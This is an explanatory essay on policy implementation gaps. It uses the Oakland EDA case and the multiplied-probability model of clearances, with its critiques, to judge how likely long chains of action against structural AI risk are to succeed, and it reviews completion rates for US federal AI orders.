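# Implementation gaps in long chains of policy action against structural AI risk

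## The Oakland project and the problem of many approvals

Implementation is the work between adopting a public policy and achieving its effect. Officials have to write rules, hire staff and sign contracts, and they usually need other people's consent to do it. Political scientists began to study implementation as a subject in its own right in the 1970s, after a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, had created very few jobs despite years of negotiation. Their findings bear on AI policy because many proposals against the slow, society-wide harms of AI would work only if legislators, agencies, standards bodies, companies, courts and sometimes foreign governments all did their part.

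Congress set up the Economic Development Administration (EDA) within the Department of Commerce in 1965 to pay for public works in places with high unemployment. The agency chose Oakland for a concentrated effort to reduce unemployment in a large city's poor neighbourhoods. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, puts the city's 1966 unemployment rate at 6.6 percent for men and 10.8 percent for women. Young black men, many of whom had left school without basic skills, were the worst affected.

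In April 1966 EDA announced about $23 million for the city. Most of the money was for a marine terminal and an aircraft hangar at the Port of Oakland, the public body that runs the harbour and the airport. The Port would build the hangar and lease it to an airline, World Airways, which would maintain its aircraft there. EDA expected the funding to create 3,000 jobs and wanted them to go to the long-term unemployed, most of whom belonged to racial minorities.

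Conditions were very favourable. Congress had appropriated the money, local leaders wanted the project, and no organised opposition formed. The work still took four and a half years and only partly succeeded. The hangar was the most delayed part, and contracts for its architectural plans were not awarded until mid-1971. The standard account is *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky 1984), first published in 1973 by two political scientists at Berkeley. The book came out of a larger research effort in the city. According to *The Oakland Project and Its Legacy*, NASA, the Urban Institute and the federal housing department funded that effort, and Oakland's government joined as a partner. The history in *Implementation* suggests that the project had created at most about 100 new jobs by the end of 1971, few of them for the people EDA intended to help.

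### Who had to agree to what

The plan needed jobs, people qualified to fill them, training for the many who were not, and a way to make employers keep their promises about whom they would hire. EDA could not provide any of these alone.

EDA and World Airways disagreed over the hiring promise from the start. EDA wanted the right to reclaim its money if it later judged that the airline had hired too few of the unemployed. World's managers refused every such clause and, after long negotiation, agreed to put only a hiring plan in the contract. Early in 1969 they withdrew that plan and offered one with fewer minority jobs, so EDA had to renegotiate an agreement it thought it already had. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011), an essay on the book's standing, quotes its remark about such problems: "Agreements had to be maintained after they were reached."

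The project then needed another approval that nobody had planned for. In 1968 the Port estimated that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than expected, and it asked EDA to cover the difference. EDA's officials used the request to press World for better hiring terms into early 1969, then turned the Port down. No construction took place in the meantime.

The training programme never opened. It needed approval from World, offices within the Department of Labor and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), California's employment department, and EDA itself. Reviews and negotiations went on for nearly two years, until HEW vetoed the plan in 1968 and World withdrew. HEW's officials were already supporting other training institutions in Oakland and came to see EDA's plan as competition for the same scarce money, though they did not object to training itself.

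Pressman and Wildavsky called each consent of this sort a *clearance*, meaning an agreement or approval that a programme needs from one actor before it can go on. A *decision point* is a moment when the people running the programme must obtain one or more clearances. Whether to approve the training plan, for example, was one decision point that required at least five clearances. For the public works programme as a whole, they went through its history, listed each decision point and the participants who had to consent there, and counted 30 decision points and 70 clearances. They then multiplied together the chances of getting each clearance and found that a programme this long looks likely to fail even when each actor is very likely to agree.

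The count of 70 includes parties one might not expect in plans for an airline hangar, such as the Navy, the General Accounting Office (which audits federal spending) and local conservation groups. EDA itself was more than one actor, which an organisation chart with one box for the agency would have hidden. It had sent a task force of mostly young staff to hurry the Oakland work along, but, as Miernyk notes, the agency's staff in Washington apparently did not share the task force's sense of urgency, and there is no evidence that the task force made the work go faster.

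Pressman and Wildavsky called the general problem the "complexity of joint action". People can agree on a programme's goal and still hold up the means, for reasons that have little to do with hostility. They may have competing commitments, as HEW had, or be busy with other projects and get to this one late. They may depend on colleagues who see no hurry, disagree about who should be in charge, or follow legal procedures that do not match those of the next office. Some support the programme but have no power to help. Without ever refusing, each can add a condition or a few months of delay, and a condition often creates a new decision point with its own clearances, as the request over the hangar's cost did.

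This is why the Oakland case made such an impression. The causes of the failure were "of a prosaic and everyday character", in another line that O'Toole quotes from the book, whereas readers tend to expect an opponent who blocked the programme, a shortage of money or an incompetent official. If the book is right about the causes, goodwill at the outset is weak evidence that a programme will succeed. A better guide is the *chain*, meaning the full set of steps, by all actors, between a proposal and its intended effect.

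The 70 clearances cover only part of the chain. A journal reviewer, whose notice appears on Contemporary Thinkers' web page about *Implementation*, points out that the study leaves out the stages in which a policy is still seeking votes and funds. The count starts once the law has passed and the money is available. For a proposal that no legislature has yet adopted, as is the case with many AI proposals, the comparable number would have to include everything Congress had already done for EDA.

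### The doubtful economic theory

Pressman and Wildavsky are mostly remembered for the 70 clearances, but they also thought the programme rested on a poor theory of how jobs are created. EDA wanted employers to hire unemployed people, but it paid for buildings and equipment in the hope that hiring would follow. Such a subsidy makes capital cheaper. A firm that accepts it may expand and take on workers, or it may produce the same output with more machinery and fewer people. Even if the firm expands, the subsidy gives it no reason to choose the long-term unemployed over applicants who already have the skills. Pressman and Wildavsky thought it would be more direct to subsidise wages, paying employers once they had hired unemployed people.

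The hangar shows the weakness, because a firm can move its existing staff into a better building without adding jobs. A newspaper photograph of the architect's drawing from April 1966, now held by the Oakland Museum of California, has a typed note on what the $10.6 million building was for. World Airways planned to bring together the maintenance, flight operations and headquarters that it then had in several buildings at the old airport. World may also have intended to grow, but EDA would have paid for the hangar either way.

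A policy can therefore go wrong in two ways. An *implementation gap* is the difference between what a policy orders or promises and what people then do. A *design failure* occurs when officials carry out a policy as planned but it does not have the intended effect. Oakland had both. EDA promised a training course that nobody ever taught, and the hangar still had no architectural contracts five years after its announcement. Both are implementation gaps. The design failure would have remained even if all 70 clearances had come through in the first year. The Port would have had its terminal and World its hangar, but EDA would already have spent its money and would have had little leverage to hold the airline to a hiring plan that the airline had been free to rewrite.

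The rest of EDA's spending suggests that the design problem was not limited to Oakland. Miernyk sorted the $861 million for the agency's 2,750 public works projects up to the end of 1972 by its connection to economic activity. Only 7 percent went to works tied to a particular plant or business that would otherwise not have come or expanded. Another 14 percent removed some obstacle to business in general. The remaining 79 percent went to what he classed as amenities, many of them water and sewer systems. These made a town a better place to live but had no link, even an indirect one, to a specific employer, so a town could complete such a project on schedule and still gain no employer. Miernyk admitted that the sorting was partly a matter of judgement, and thought that any bias favoured EDA. He also warned that public works can take many years to produce benefits, so an early assessment may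 be too harsh.

The two kinds of failure are hard to separate in practice, because a policy's design can lengthen the chain of action needed to carry it out. EDA had to negotiate and police a hiring plan only because it was paying for a building. Pressman and Wildavsky argued that much of the paperwork that took up those years would have been unnecessary if EDA had paid by the worker hired. Some of the 70 clearances were therefore needed only because of the flawed theory.

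Writers have used the distinction carelessly. Linder and Peters (1987) complained in *A Design Perspective on Policy Implementation* that "implementation" had become so popular that it had lost all clarity, and that writers were using it to explain the success or failure of a great many policies. The complaint is fair, and it matters in practice. More inspectors may help if a law fails because nobody enforced it, but if what the law requires does no good, they will only increase compliance with a useless rule.

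### How much the case can bear

The book's evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. O'Toole, who studies public administration at the University of Georgia, calls its claims to originality "dubious". Pressman and Wildavsky wrote that they had no earlier literature to rely on, but O'Toole judges that they in effect ignored almost the whole field of public administration, which held many relevant studies. He also observes that they told a gripping story first and fitted the theory to it afterwards.

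The two scholars who counted the Oakland programme's approvals already knew that it had disappointed. Their count can describe what happened, but it cannot test whether many approvals cause failure, because it does not show how many other programmes needed 70 clearances and got them without much trouble. The number is also uncertain, since different people could count "offices within the Department of Labor" as one clearance or three. None of this makes the account of the delays wrong. Oakland provides a good description of a mechanism, but an estimate of how often programmes stall has to come from other evidence.

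Not everyone has agreed that the programme failed. LocalWiki's *Oakland's Not for Burning* describes a 1968 book of that title by Amory Bradford, EDA's special representative in the city, which presented the programme as a success. Five years later, Oakland's mayor, John Reading, wrote a letter protesting a favourable newspaper review of Pressman and Wildavsky. He wrote that the Port had recently reported more than 5,000 jobs as a result of the marine terminal and an industrial park, with minority workers holding about 40 percent of them. Miernyk, who recounts the exchange, could not settle it because the available employment figures covered five counties. Unemployment in that whole area rose from 5.0 percent in 1965 to 5.7 percent in 1972.

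The mayor's figure deserves some caution. It came from the body that had received the grants, and the letter, as Miernyk quotes it, does not show how many of those jobs would have existed anyway or how many went to the long-term unemployed. The figure also leaves out the hangar, the most expensive single promise. But it suggests that the terminal became a going concern and that a count taken in 1971 may have come too early, so the final number of jobs remains uncertain even though the delay is well established.

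Such quarrels reflect a dispute over what success means, which occupied implementation researchers through the 1970s and 1980s. Top-down researchers, such as Pressman and Wildavsky, measure how far practice falls short of the goals in official documents. Bottom-up researchers start with the people who deliver the service, such as teachers, benefits clerks and job counsellors. They ask why practice varies from place to place, and treat the official goal as one influence among several. In 1990 Goggin and colleagues called for a synthesis of the two approaches, with larger samples and proper measurement in place of single case studies and checklists. Hupe finds in *What Happens on the Ground* that quantitative studies have since dealt reasonably well with the problem of having too many possible causes for too few cases. He thinks other problems remain open, including how to treat policies that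 pass through several layers of government and the politics that continues after a law has passed. The choice of approach changes the findings. If a local office bends a rule to fit its clients, a top-down researcher will see an implementation gap, while a bottom-up researcher may conclude that the office made a bad rule work. For a policy meant to prevent a specific harm, the top-down question of whether it did so has to come first, but a researcher who never asks the bottom-up question will mistake many sensible adaptations for failures.

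### Structural AI risk

*Structural AI risk* is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, rather than from a single accident or misuse. There may be no fault for engineers to find, as there is when an AI system breaks down, and no culprit for the police to find, as there is when a criminal uses AI to write malicious software. For example, a firm replaces its clerks with AI because its competitors have done so and it would otherwise lose business. Its competitors reason the same way. Each decision makes sense for the firm that makes it, but together the decisions may produce an outcome that none of the firms would have chosen.

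A prominent example of structural AI risk is *gradual disempowerment*, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Institutions now depend on people. Employers need workers, who can bargain or leave. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and so have some reason to keep them content. Publishers and broadcasters need writers and an audience. If AI comes to do most of this work, those institutions could keep running, perhaps very efficiently, with less and less reason to consider what people want. This could happen without a coup or takeover, and there may be no identifiable day when control passed.

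Remedies for this type of harm tend to need many actors. A developer who finds a dangerous fault in a model can often repair it alone, but a firm that declines to automate bears the whole cost of its restraint and changes very little, because its customers can go to a rival. The same holds for a country whose industries can move abroad. A remedy therefore has to bind most of the competitors at once, which usually requires legislation, an agency to write the detailed rules, technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and in some cases an agreement between governments. The harm also involves several institutions that answer to different authorities. For instance, legislators and a finance ministry decide whether to tax automated labour, but they have no say over how courts or broadcasters use AI.

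Many remedies for structural AI risk would be harder to implement than the Oakland project in one respect. EDA was giving money to people who wanted it, whereas these remedies would reduce companies' revenue or slow them down. Companies with a great deal to lose can be expected to organise against them, which would add real opposition to the ordinary friction of joint action. Implementation would be easier in another respect, because a legislature can compel an AI company to act without its consent, while EDA could only bargain with World Airways. Compulsion removes a clearance from the chain, although the company can add one back by going to court.

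## How the chance of success falls as required steps are added

A lawsuit that adds a clearance to a chain, or a legal power that removes one, changes the chance that the whole programme succeeds. Pressman and Wildavsky estimated this effect with a rule from elementary probability. The chance that two *independent* steps both succeed is the chance that the first succeeds multiplied by the chance that the second succeeds. Two steps are independent if the outcome of one does not change the chance of success at the other.

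Suppose a programme needs a grant from a ministry and a permit from a city, and officials in each place agree nine times in ten. Out of 100 such programmes, 90 get the grant. The city then gives a permit to nine-tenths of those 90, which leaves 81. If the programme also needs a lease from a port, and the port's managers agree nine times in ten as well, about 73 of the original 100 get through. Every further approval removes another tenth of whatever is left. If *n* independent steps must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability *P* that the whole programme succeeds is

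P = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

Oakland's public works programme needed 70 clearances. The table shows the chance of getting all 70 at various success rates per clearance, and the number of steps at which the chance of completing them all drops below one half at each rate.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that all 70 steps succeed | Steps that take the chance below one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.00000016 | 4 |
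| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.028 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.93 | 693 |

Pressman and Wildavsky published a table of this kind in 1973. Elinor Bowen recalculated their figures in a 1982 critique of the model, and the values above are the correct products. The rates in the left-hand column are illustrative rather than measured.

A programme that needs seventy steps, each of which succeeds 95 times in 100, has less than 3 chances in 100 of completing them all, even though most people would regard any one of those steps as close to settled. The chance is the same whether the steps are taken one after another or all at once. An agency that applies for ten permits in the same month will probably finish sooner than one that applies for them in turn, but it still needs all ten.

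### Working with the formula

The right-hand column comes from setting the total at one half and solving for the number of steps. If pⁿ = 0.5, then n × ln p = ln 0.5, where ln is the natural logarithm, so

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

With a success rate of 0.95 per step, the chance of completing the whole chain falls to one half at 13.5 steps, so it is just above one half after 13 steps and just below after 14. When the success rate *p* is close to 1, dividing 0.69 by the chance of failure at each step gives a quicker estimate of this number. A failure rate of 1 in 100 gives 69 steps, and 1 in 1,000 gives about 690. Officials who make each step ten times less likely to fail can therefore use a chain about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

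The formula also works in the other direction. To reach a target *P* over *n* steps, each step needs a rate of

p = P^(1/n)

If a proposal requires 10 independent steps, each step needs a 0.933 probability of success for an even chance overall, and about 0.99 for a 90 percent chance. This may be the most useful form of the arithmetic in a debate. An advocate who thinks such a proposal will probably work is committed to the view that its steps succeed, on average, more than 93 percent of the time, and a sceptic can ask whether similar steps have ever gone that well.

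Real steps are rarely equally likely to succeed. The general form multiplies whatever the separate rates happen to be:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A hypothetical proposal needs a new statute (0.2 chance of success), a budget (0.8), an agency rule (0.7), a technical standard (0.7) and a victory in court (0.8). Multiplying these gives an overall chance of about 0.06. If the agency already had the legal power, the statute would be unnecessary and the chance would rise to about 0.31.

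Removing a step usually raises a chain's chance of success more than improving the step does. Raising a step's chance from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the chain's chance by 1.2, while removing the step replaces 0.5 with 1 and doubles it. Neither ratio depends on the length of the rest of the chain. Removal gains little when the step was already likely to succeed. Removing a step with a 0.95 chance multiplies the chain's chance by only 1.05. Someone with little time to improve a plan should therefore look for its weak steps first, since cutting a dozen routine signatures may help less than bypassing one hostile committee.

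An average can hide a weak step. If nine steps each have a 0.99 chance of success and a tenth has a 0.10 chance, the average is about 0.90. Ten steps at 0.90 would give an overall chance of 0.35, but multiplying the actual figures gives 0.09. A single powerful opponent therefore lowers a long programme's chance of success much more than the average rate of agreement would suggest, which matters for any proposal that would cost a few large companies a lot of money.

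### The assumptions and the Oakland record

Bowen listed five assumptions behind the multiplication: every step is necessary, the steps are independent, each actor answers yes or no, the two answers exclude each other, and the order of the steps does not matter. The Oakland programme departed from all five to some degree.

Much of the Oakland programme continued after several refusals, which could not have happened if every step had been necessary. HEW's veto ended the training course but not the marine terminal, and EDA's refusal of extra money did not end the hangar project. Whether a clearance was necessary depends on what one counts as success. The training course mattered a great deal for employing the long-term unemployed but hardly at all for building a terminal, and a single product of 70 terms cannot show that difference.

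The assumption that the steps are independent is less realistic. The 70 clearances involved only about 18 different combinations of actors, so the same people made decisions repeatedly, with the same interests and grudges. EDA's officials also tied their decision on the Port's extra money to their bargaining with World over jobs. In such a programme, the outcome of one step often changes the chance of success at the next.

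Counting 18 steps instead of 70 is enough to change the conclusion. If each combination of actors had decided once and kept to its answer, the programme would have had 18 independent steps. Its chance of success would then rise from 0.028 to 0.40 at a rate of 0.95 per step, and from 0.0006 to 0.15 at a rate of 0.90. Eighteen is too few for Oakland, because World did change its answer, but 70 is probably too many, and the record does not establish an indisputable number in between.

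Few of the answers in Oakland were a plain yes or no. In the formula, an approval that comes two years late counts as a complete success, even if costs have risen in the meantime. A participant who said yes could also say no later. An analyst could record World Airways' first hiring plan and its weaker replacement as one success, as a success followed by a failure, or as two successes, and would get a different *n* and *p* each time.

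Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the same result in any order, but the order of the steps still mattered in Oakland. If EDA had insisted on a binding hiring promise before it announced the money, the airline would have had more to lose by refusing. Refusals also waste less work when they come earlier. HEW's veto of the training plan would have been just as final in the first month, but it would have wasted far less work.

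Most of these departures make the formula too pessimistic about a programme like Oakland's. Optional steps, familiar partners and negotiable answers all give a programme chances to succeed that pⁿ leaves out, and Bowen was much more hopeful about implementation after allowing for some of them. Broken promises make the formula too optimistic, because a list of clearances includes an agreement only once, when the parties reach it.

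### Alexander's critique

Taken literally, the formula makes it hard to explain how governments accomplish anything. O'Toole observes that Pressman and Wildavsky encouraged readers to expect frequent problems and perhaps a rare success. Yet governments do pay pensions, build motorways and inspect meat. If half of all programmes with 70 clearances succeed, the formula implies that the typical clearance succeeds about 99 percent of the time. Either officials agree much more reliably than most people would expect, or the formula is wrong for such programmes.

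Scholars came to call this puzzle the Pressman–Wildavsky paradox. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) found that the model did badly on three tests: how sensitive its result is, what evidence supports its range of probabilities, and how well it fits implementation in general.

Alexander concluded that the supposed proof depends on the model's assumptions and computations. In the table above, raising the success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.99 makes success over 70 steps almost 800 times as likely. Raising every rate by just one percent of itself, for example from 0.90 to 0.909, doubles the chance of completing all 70 steps.

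It would be very hard to measure approval rates precisely enough to estimate the chance of completing a long chain. If a researcher checked 100 clearances and found that officials had granted 95 of them, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.89 to 0.98. The chance of completing 70 steps would then lie between about 0.0003 and 0.24, a range too wide to show whether the programme was hopeless or merely unlikely to succeed.

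Alexander also found no empirical basis for the probability estimates. This is a serious fault in the original argument, but supporters of the model can try to fix it by measuring how often each kind of step succeeds. Some steps in AI policy now have enough of a record to do this.

Alexander's last conclusion is that the model fits only one special case of implementation. The formula works best when a fixed list of separate actors, each with a veto, decide once on a plan that nobody may change. A treaty that cannot enter into force until every signatory has ratified it comes fairly close to this case, but a regulator that writes a rule, revises it after complaints and tries again does not.

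Alexander added that successful implementation may require organisations to depend on one another. If so, counting each actor only as another obstacle could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether adding one helps or hurts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a programme has five steps, each with a 0.8 chance of success, which gives a total of 0.33. Its managers bring in a sixth participant, who has a 0.9 chance of agreeing and whose help raises each of the other five steps to 0.9. The total rises to 0.53, although the chain is longer. A partner that useful may be rare, but an extra clearance is certain to lower the total only if the other rates stay the same.

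Neither critique prompted much testing. In *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, Hupe (2011) examines the belief that the more links a policy passes through, the less likely the result is to match the intention. He finds that policy makers still commonly hold this belief and that researchers have hardly investigated it since Bowen wrote. After half a century, the best-known claim in implementation research still rests mainly on arithmetic and one famous example. Scholars in several fields have instead begun to study how particular factors between a government's intentions and its performance affect the result.

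### How to count the steps

Multiplying the chances of each step is easy to misuse because there is no natural unit for a step. An agency's approval of a new rule can count as one step, or as four: a draft, a legal review, a public consultation and a signature. If the whole approval has a 0.9 chance of success, the chances of the four stages must multiply to 0.9, so each stage needs a chance of about 0.974 if all are equal. An analyst who instead gives each stage 0.9 will get 0.66 for the same approval, only because it was divided into more steps.

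The error grows quickly over a whole proposal. In the next table, an analyst has divided a proposal into ten steps, each with an illustrative success rate of 0.9, which gives the whole proposal a 0.35 chance of success. The other rows show the results if the analyst had divided the same proposal into fewer or more steps.

| Steps listed | Total if every listed step gets 0.9 | Rate per step that keeps the total at 0.35 |
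|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.98 |

An analyst who gives every step a 0.9 chance of success can make the same proposal look likely or unlikely to succeed by changing how many steps they divide it into, without any single estimate looking unreasonable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, has called this kind of mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In a 2016 post, he argued that people tend to give middling probabilities to whatever stages they have in front of them, so a long enough list will push the estimated chance of anything towards zero. Warnings about overconfidence make this worse, because a careful person then hesitates to assign 0.98 even to a step that deserves it. Yudkowsky added that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages. The essay *disjunctive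 arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that slightly low estimates for many steps are enough to produce a very low overall probability. Its title refers to the opposite mistake, which can occur when any one of several events would be enough.

Yudkowsky's main example was the American forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. The reference entry *multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive, from a "free-for-all" through the early votes in Iowa and New Hampshire to an "endgame". Silver put the chance at each stage at 50 percent at best, which gives at most a 1.6 percent chance of passing all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. On Silver's figures the chance of passing the last two should have been 25 percent, but the figure in prediction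 markets was about 75 percent.

One surprising result cannot show that 2 percent was a bad forecast in August, and Yudkowsky grants that a low figure might have been reasonable at the time. The 25 percent is much harder to defend, partly because the stages were far from independent. Four successes should have raised everyone's estimate of the candidate's chances at the fifth. The markets' figure also required probabilities of about 0.8 and 0.9 for the last two stages, which few cautious analysts would have assigned beforehand to a candidate they thought would lose.

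Breaking a forecast into stages is a sound method, and Yudkowsky went too far in advising people never to use it. He had singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already took the earlier steps into account and that he knew of no other route nearly as likely as the one he had broken down. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. In the same discussion, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. That is only an anecdote, but it comes from a setting where forecasts were compared with outcomes. Analysts go wrong when they give a small stage a rate that would suit a much bigger one.

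Kaufman left out the steps he thought very likely to succeed in a later version of his model. This is sensible for policies too. Giving twenty near-certain steps a cautious probability of 0.98 each would cut a proposal's estimated chance of success by a third. At 0.999 each, which may be more accurate for routine steps such as a ministry printing its own forms, they would cut it by 2 percent.

Too little detail can also mislead. Someone who writes "governments agree" as a single step and gives it a probability of 0.5 has probably not thought about how many ministries, parliaments and courts the phrase covers. The steps should match the available evidence. If there are records of how often agencies issue the rules that a statute orders, "the agency issues the rule" should be one step, divided further only if there are separate records for drafting and consultation. A step belongs on the list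 if some actor could stop or change the programme at that point. Analysts comparing two proposals should describe both in the same amount of detail, because otherwise the one they know better will tend to look worse.

### What survives

If every step is necessary, a programme cannot be more likely to succeed than its least likely step. This part of the model holds even if the steps are not independent and their probabilities are not known precisely. For example, a proposal that depends on a treaty with a 10 percent chance of success has at most a 10 percent chance itself.

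Many people overestimate the chance that several events will all occur. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) used several procedures to ask people how likely it was that three independent events would all occur. Fewer than half consistently judged the combination to be no more likely than its least likely event, and as a group they greatly overestimated the chance of all three. A government programme is very different from a set of three independent events, and experienced officials may judge their own programmes better. Still, if people have this much trouble with three events, feeling confident that a ten-step policy will work is weak evidence that it will.

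Fischhoff found that people who judge a combination as a whole tend to overestimate its probability, while Yudkowsky warned that multiplying a long list of cautious guesses tends to underestimate it. An analyst can therefore learn something by using both methods. Suppose an adviser feels that a ten-step proposal has an even chance of success, then gives each step a probability of 0.8. The product is 0.11, whereas an even chance needs 0.933 per step. The calculation shows that the two estimates conflict, but not how to resolve the conflict. The adviser has to find reasons to raise the probabilities of particular steps, show that the steps depend on one another in a way that raises the overall chance, or give up the even chance.

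Comparisons between similar plans are more reliable than estimates of a plan's overall chance of success. Suppose two versions of a proposal share nine steps, and one also needs a treaty. If adding the treaty does not change the success rates of the shared steps, the longer version's chance of success is the shorter version's multiplied by the chance of getting the treaty once the other nine steps have succeeded. If that chance is one in four, the longer version is a quarter as likely to succeed, whatever the success rates of the shared steps.

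## How often single steps in AI policy are completed

For some kinds of step in AI policy, researchers and auditors have collected the evidence that Alexander found missing from Pressman and Wildavsky's model. Some have gone through American federal orders line by line to see what agencies did, and others have checked on employers in New York and on the large AI companies. The completion rates they found range from about 5 percent to about 90 percent, and much of that spread depends on what they counted as a step and how much proof they required.

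### Orders to federal agencies

A US president can instruct federal agencies by executive order, without a vote in Congress. President Trump issued two such orders on AI in his first term, in February 2019 and December 2020, and Congress passed the AI in Government Act in December 2020. These three measures required agencies, among other things, to list the AI systems they used and identify their powers to regulate AI.

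In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI treated each legal requirement as a step and searched for public evidence of completion at more than 200 agencies. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) report in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that the review could verify completion of fewer than 40 percent of 45 requirements. Congress responded to the criticism by holding hearings and asking agencies for regular updates.

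President Biden's order of October 2023 was much longer, with 150 requirements by Stanford's count, but it defined tasks more clearly and said who had to do them and often by when. After 90 days, the White House published a fact sheet saying that agencies had completed all 21 requirements then due. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) counted a requirement as implemented only if there was evidence apart from the fact sheet, such as an agency's announcement or independent reporting. It verified 11 of the 21 as fully implemented, judged eight to be in progress, and found no conclusive evidence for the other two.

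Some of these judgements were easy. The National Science Foundation had to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which provides computing power and data for research, and the pilot had a public website. The State Department's case was less clear. It had started a trial of visa renewal interviews inside the United States, but the order also required it to keep enough appointments available for AI experts, so the researchers marked the work as in progress. According to the fact sheet, the Department of Transportation had set up a new working group, but the researchers could find no other trace of it.

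The same 21 items therefore give a success rate of 90 percent or 52 percent, depending on whether work in progress counts. Stanford's first announcement led with 90 percent, while Stanford HAI's later summary, *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, gives 52 percent. By day 180, 69 requirements had come due. The White House again said all of them were complete, but the researchers could confirm 49, or 71 percent.

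This was a clear improvement on the earlier orders. The researchers partly credited clearer instructions and public scrutiny, which is plausible, but they could not separate the effects of these from those of the change of administration or the type of work. Many of the early actions were also modest. Agencies had set up two task forces and published seven requests for information or comment, and the more substantive rule-making was still to come.

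### What remained after January 2025

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A second order that month called for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to revise two of its memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. OMB replaced both in April.

Much of the completed work survived. Gaikwad and colleagues found that the replacement memorandum on AI use kept the inventories of AI systems, the right to appeal and human oversight. However, OMB dropped the requirements to tell people about the use of AI and to let them opt out. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 94 government-wide AI requirements in force in July 2025, including the duty to have a chief AI officer. Some of the 94 came from Trump's own orders of 2019 and 2020.

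NAIRR also continued. It began with 10 federal agencies and 25 outside partners. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a review by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, reports that the programme has 13 agencies and 28 private contributors and has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students.

Several of the requirements OMB kept help the government use AI or keep track of it, which the new administration also wanted to do. The notice and opt-out requirements, which OMB dropped, mainly served people outside government. This difference only partly explains OMB's choices, because the right to appeal also served people outside government and OMB kept it.

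The reversal means that any completion rate used to estimate probabilities needs a date. An analyst who recorded the notice requirement as adopted in 2024 would have been right at the time but out of date a year later. For policies that have to restrain AI for decades, analysts would therefore also need to estimate the chance that each completed step lasts.

### From filing a plan to explaining it

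OMB's 2024 memorandum on AI use required agencies to publish either a compliance plan or a written statement that they did not use AI. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) examines what was public by 20 October 2024. It focuses on 35 agencies: 24 named in a law on financial management and 11 others with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 22 (63 percent) had posted a plan or statement by the deadline, and 30 (86 percent) had done so within a few weeks of it. Under the 2019 order, only 12 percent of the agencies it covered had ever published the required plan.

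Including smaller agencies, 42 filed a full plan. Of these plans, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI. Twenty-five agencies reported that they were developing staff guidance on generative AI. Fourteen specified safeguards and oversight, and nine explained how the safeguards worked in practice.

| What the agency's plan contained | Agencies | Share of the 42 |
|---|---|---|
| An internal AI governance body | 37 | 88% |
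| Work on generative AI guidance | 25 | 60% |
| Safeguards and oversight mechanisms | 14 | 33% |
| An account of how the safeguards work | 9 | 21% |

An agency can satisfy an order to file a plan with a few pages that commit it to very little. The 86 percent is a good filing rate, but it is far too high as an estimate of the chance that an agency has working safeguards. The lower figures are also limited because they all describe documents. An agency may run a safeguard that its plan leaves out, or describe one that nobody uses.

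Staffing followed a similar pattern. Ninety-four percent of the 35 agencies had publicly named a chief AI officer. Across all 266 agencies in the study, 89 percent of publicly named officers already had another main job, such as chief information officer. About two-thirds of agencies had not specifically requested money for AI in their 2025 budgets, though uncertainty over federal spending may partly explain this. Agencies that requested money for the officer's work asked for $270,000 on average, excluding the Department of Defense, which asked for $435 million.

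Rules for agencies also have to reach the organisations that agencies fund. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a count of 407 federal funding opportunities related to AI, nine of which contained explicit guardrails for its use. Many of the other 398 may not have needed guardrails, so the share without them is not a failure rate. But the count suggests that safeguards in central policy seldom get into grant terms without a further step.

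### Recommendations to agencies

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) audited the same agencies and assessed whether each had met all the AI requirements that applied to it. Ten of the 23 had met all of them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Twenty agencies had reported uses of AI, but only five gave comprehensive information about each use. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, most of which agreed with theirs at least in part.

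By July 2025 the agencies had implemented four of the 35 recommendations, or 11 percent. Even that small number is hard to interpret. The Office of Personnel Management satisfied two of the four with one memorandum in February 2024. In another, GAO had asked OMB for a public roadmap of its AI guidance. OMB disagreed with the recommendation, and GAO closed it in July 2024, reasoning that Biden's order contained the necessary list of actions and deadlines. Trump has since rescinded that order, yet the recommendation still counts as implemented. The Department of Transportation satisfied the fourth with a plan.

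The 11 percent is too low to serve as a general rate for federal tasks. GAO makes recommendations only where an agency has fallen short, so the list leaves out what agencies did without prompting. The figure is better evidence of how quickly agencies fix a known omission. In 2024 the departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and the Interior all gave GAO dates for finishing some of this work, none later than January 2025. Six months after the last of those dates, GAO counted none of their recommendations as implemented. A new administration had taken office in the meantime, which may explain some of the delay.

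GAO found that the Small Business Administration had still not consistently disclosed its uses of AI more than five years after the government first required inventories of them (Collins, 2026, *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*).

### The AI Action Plan after a year

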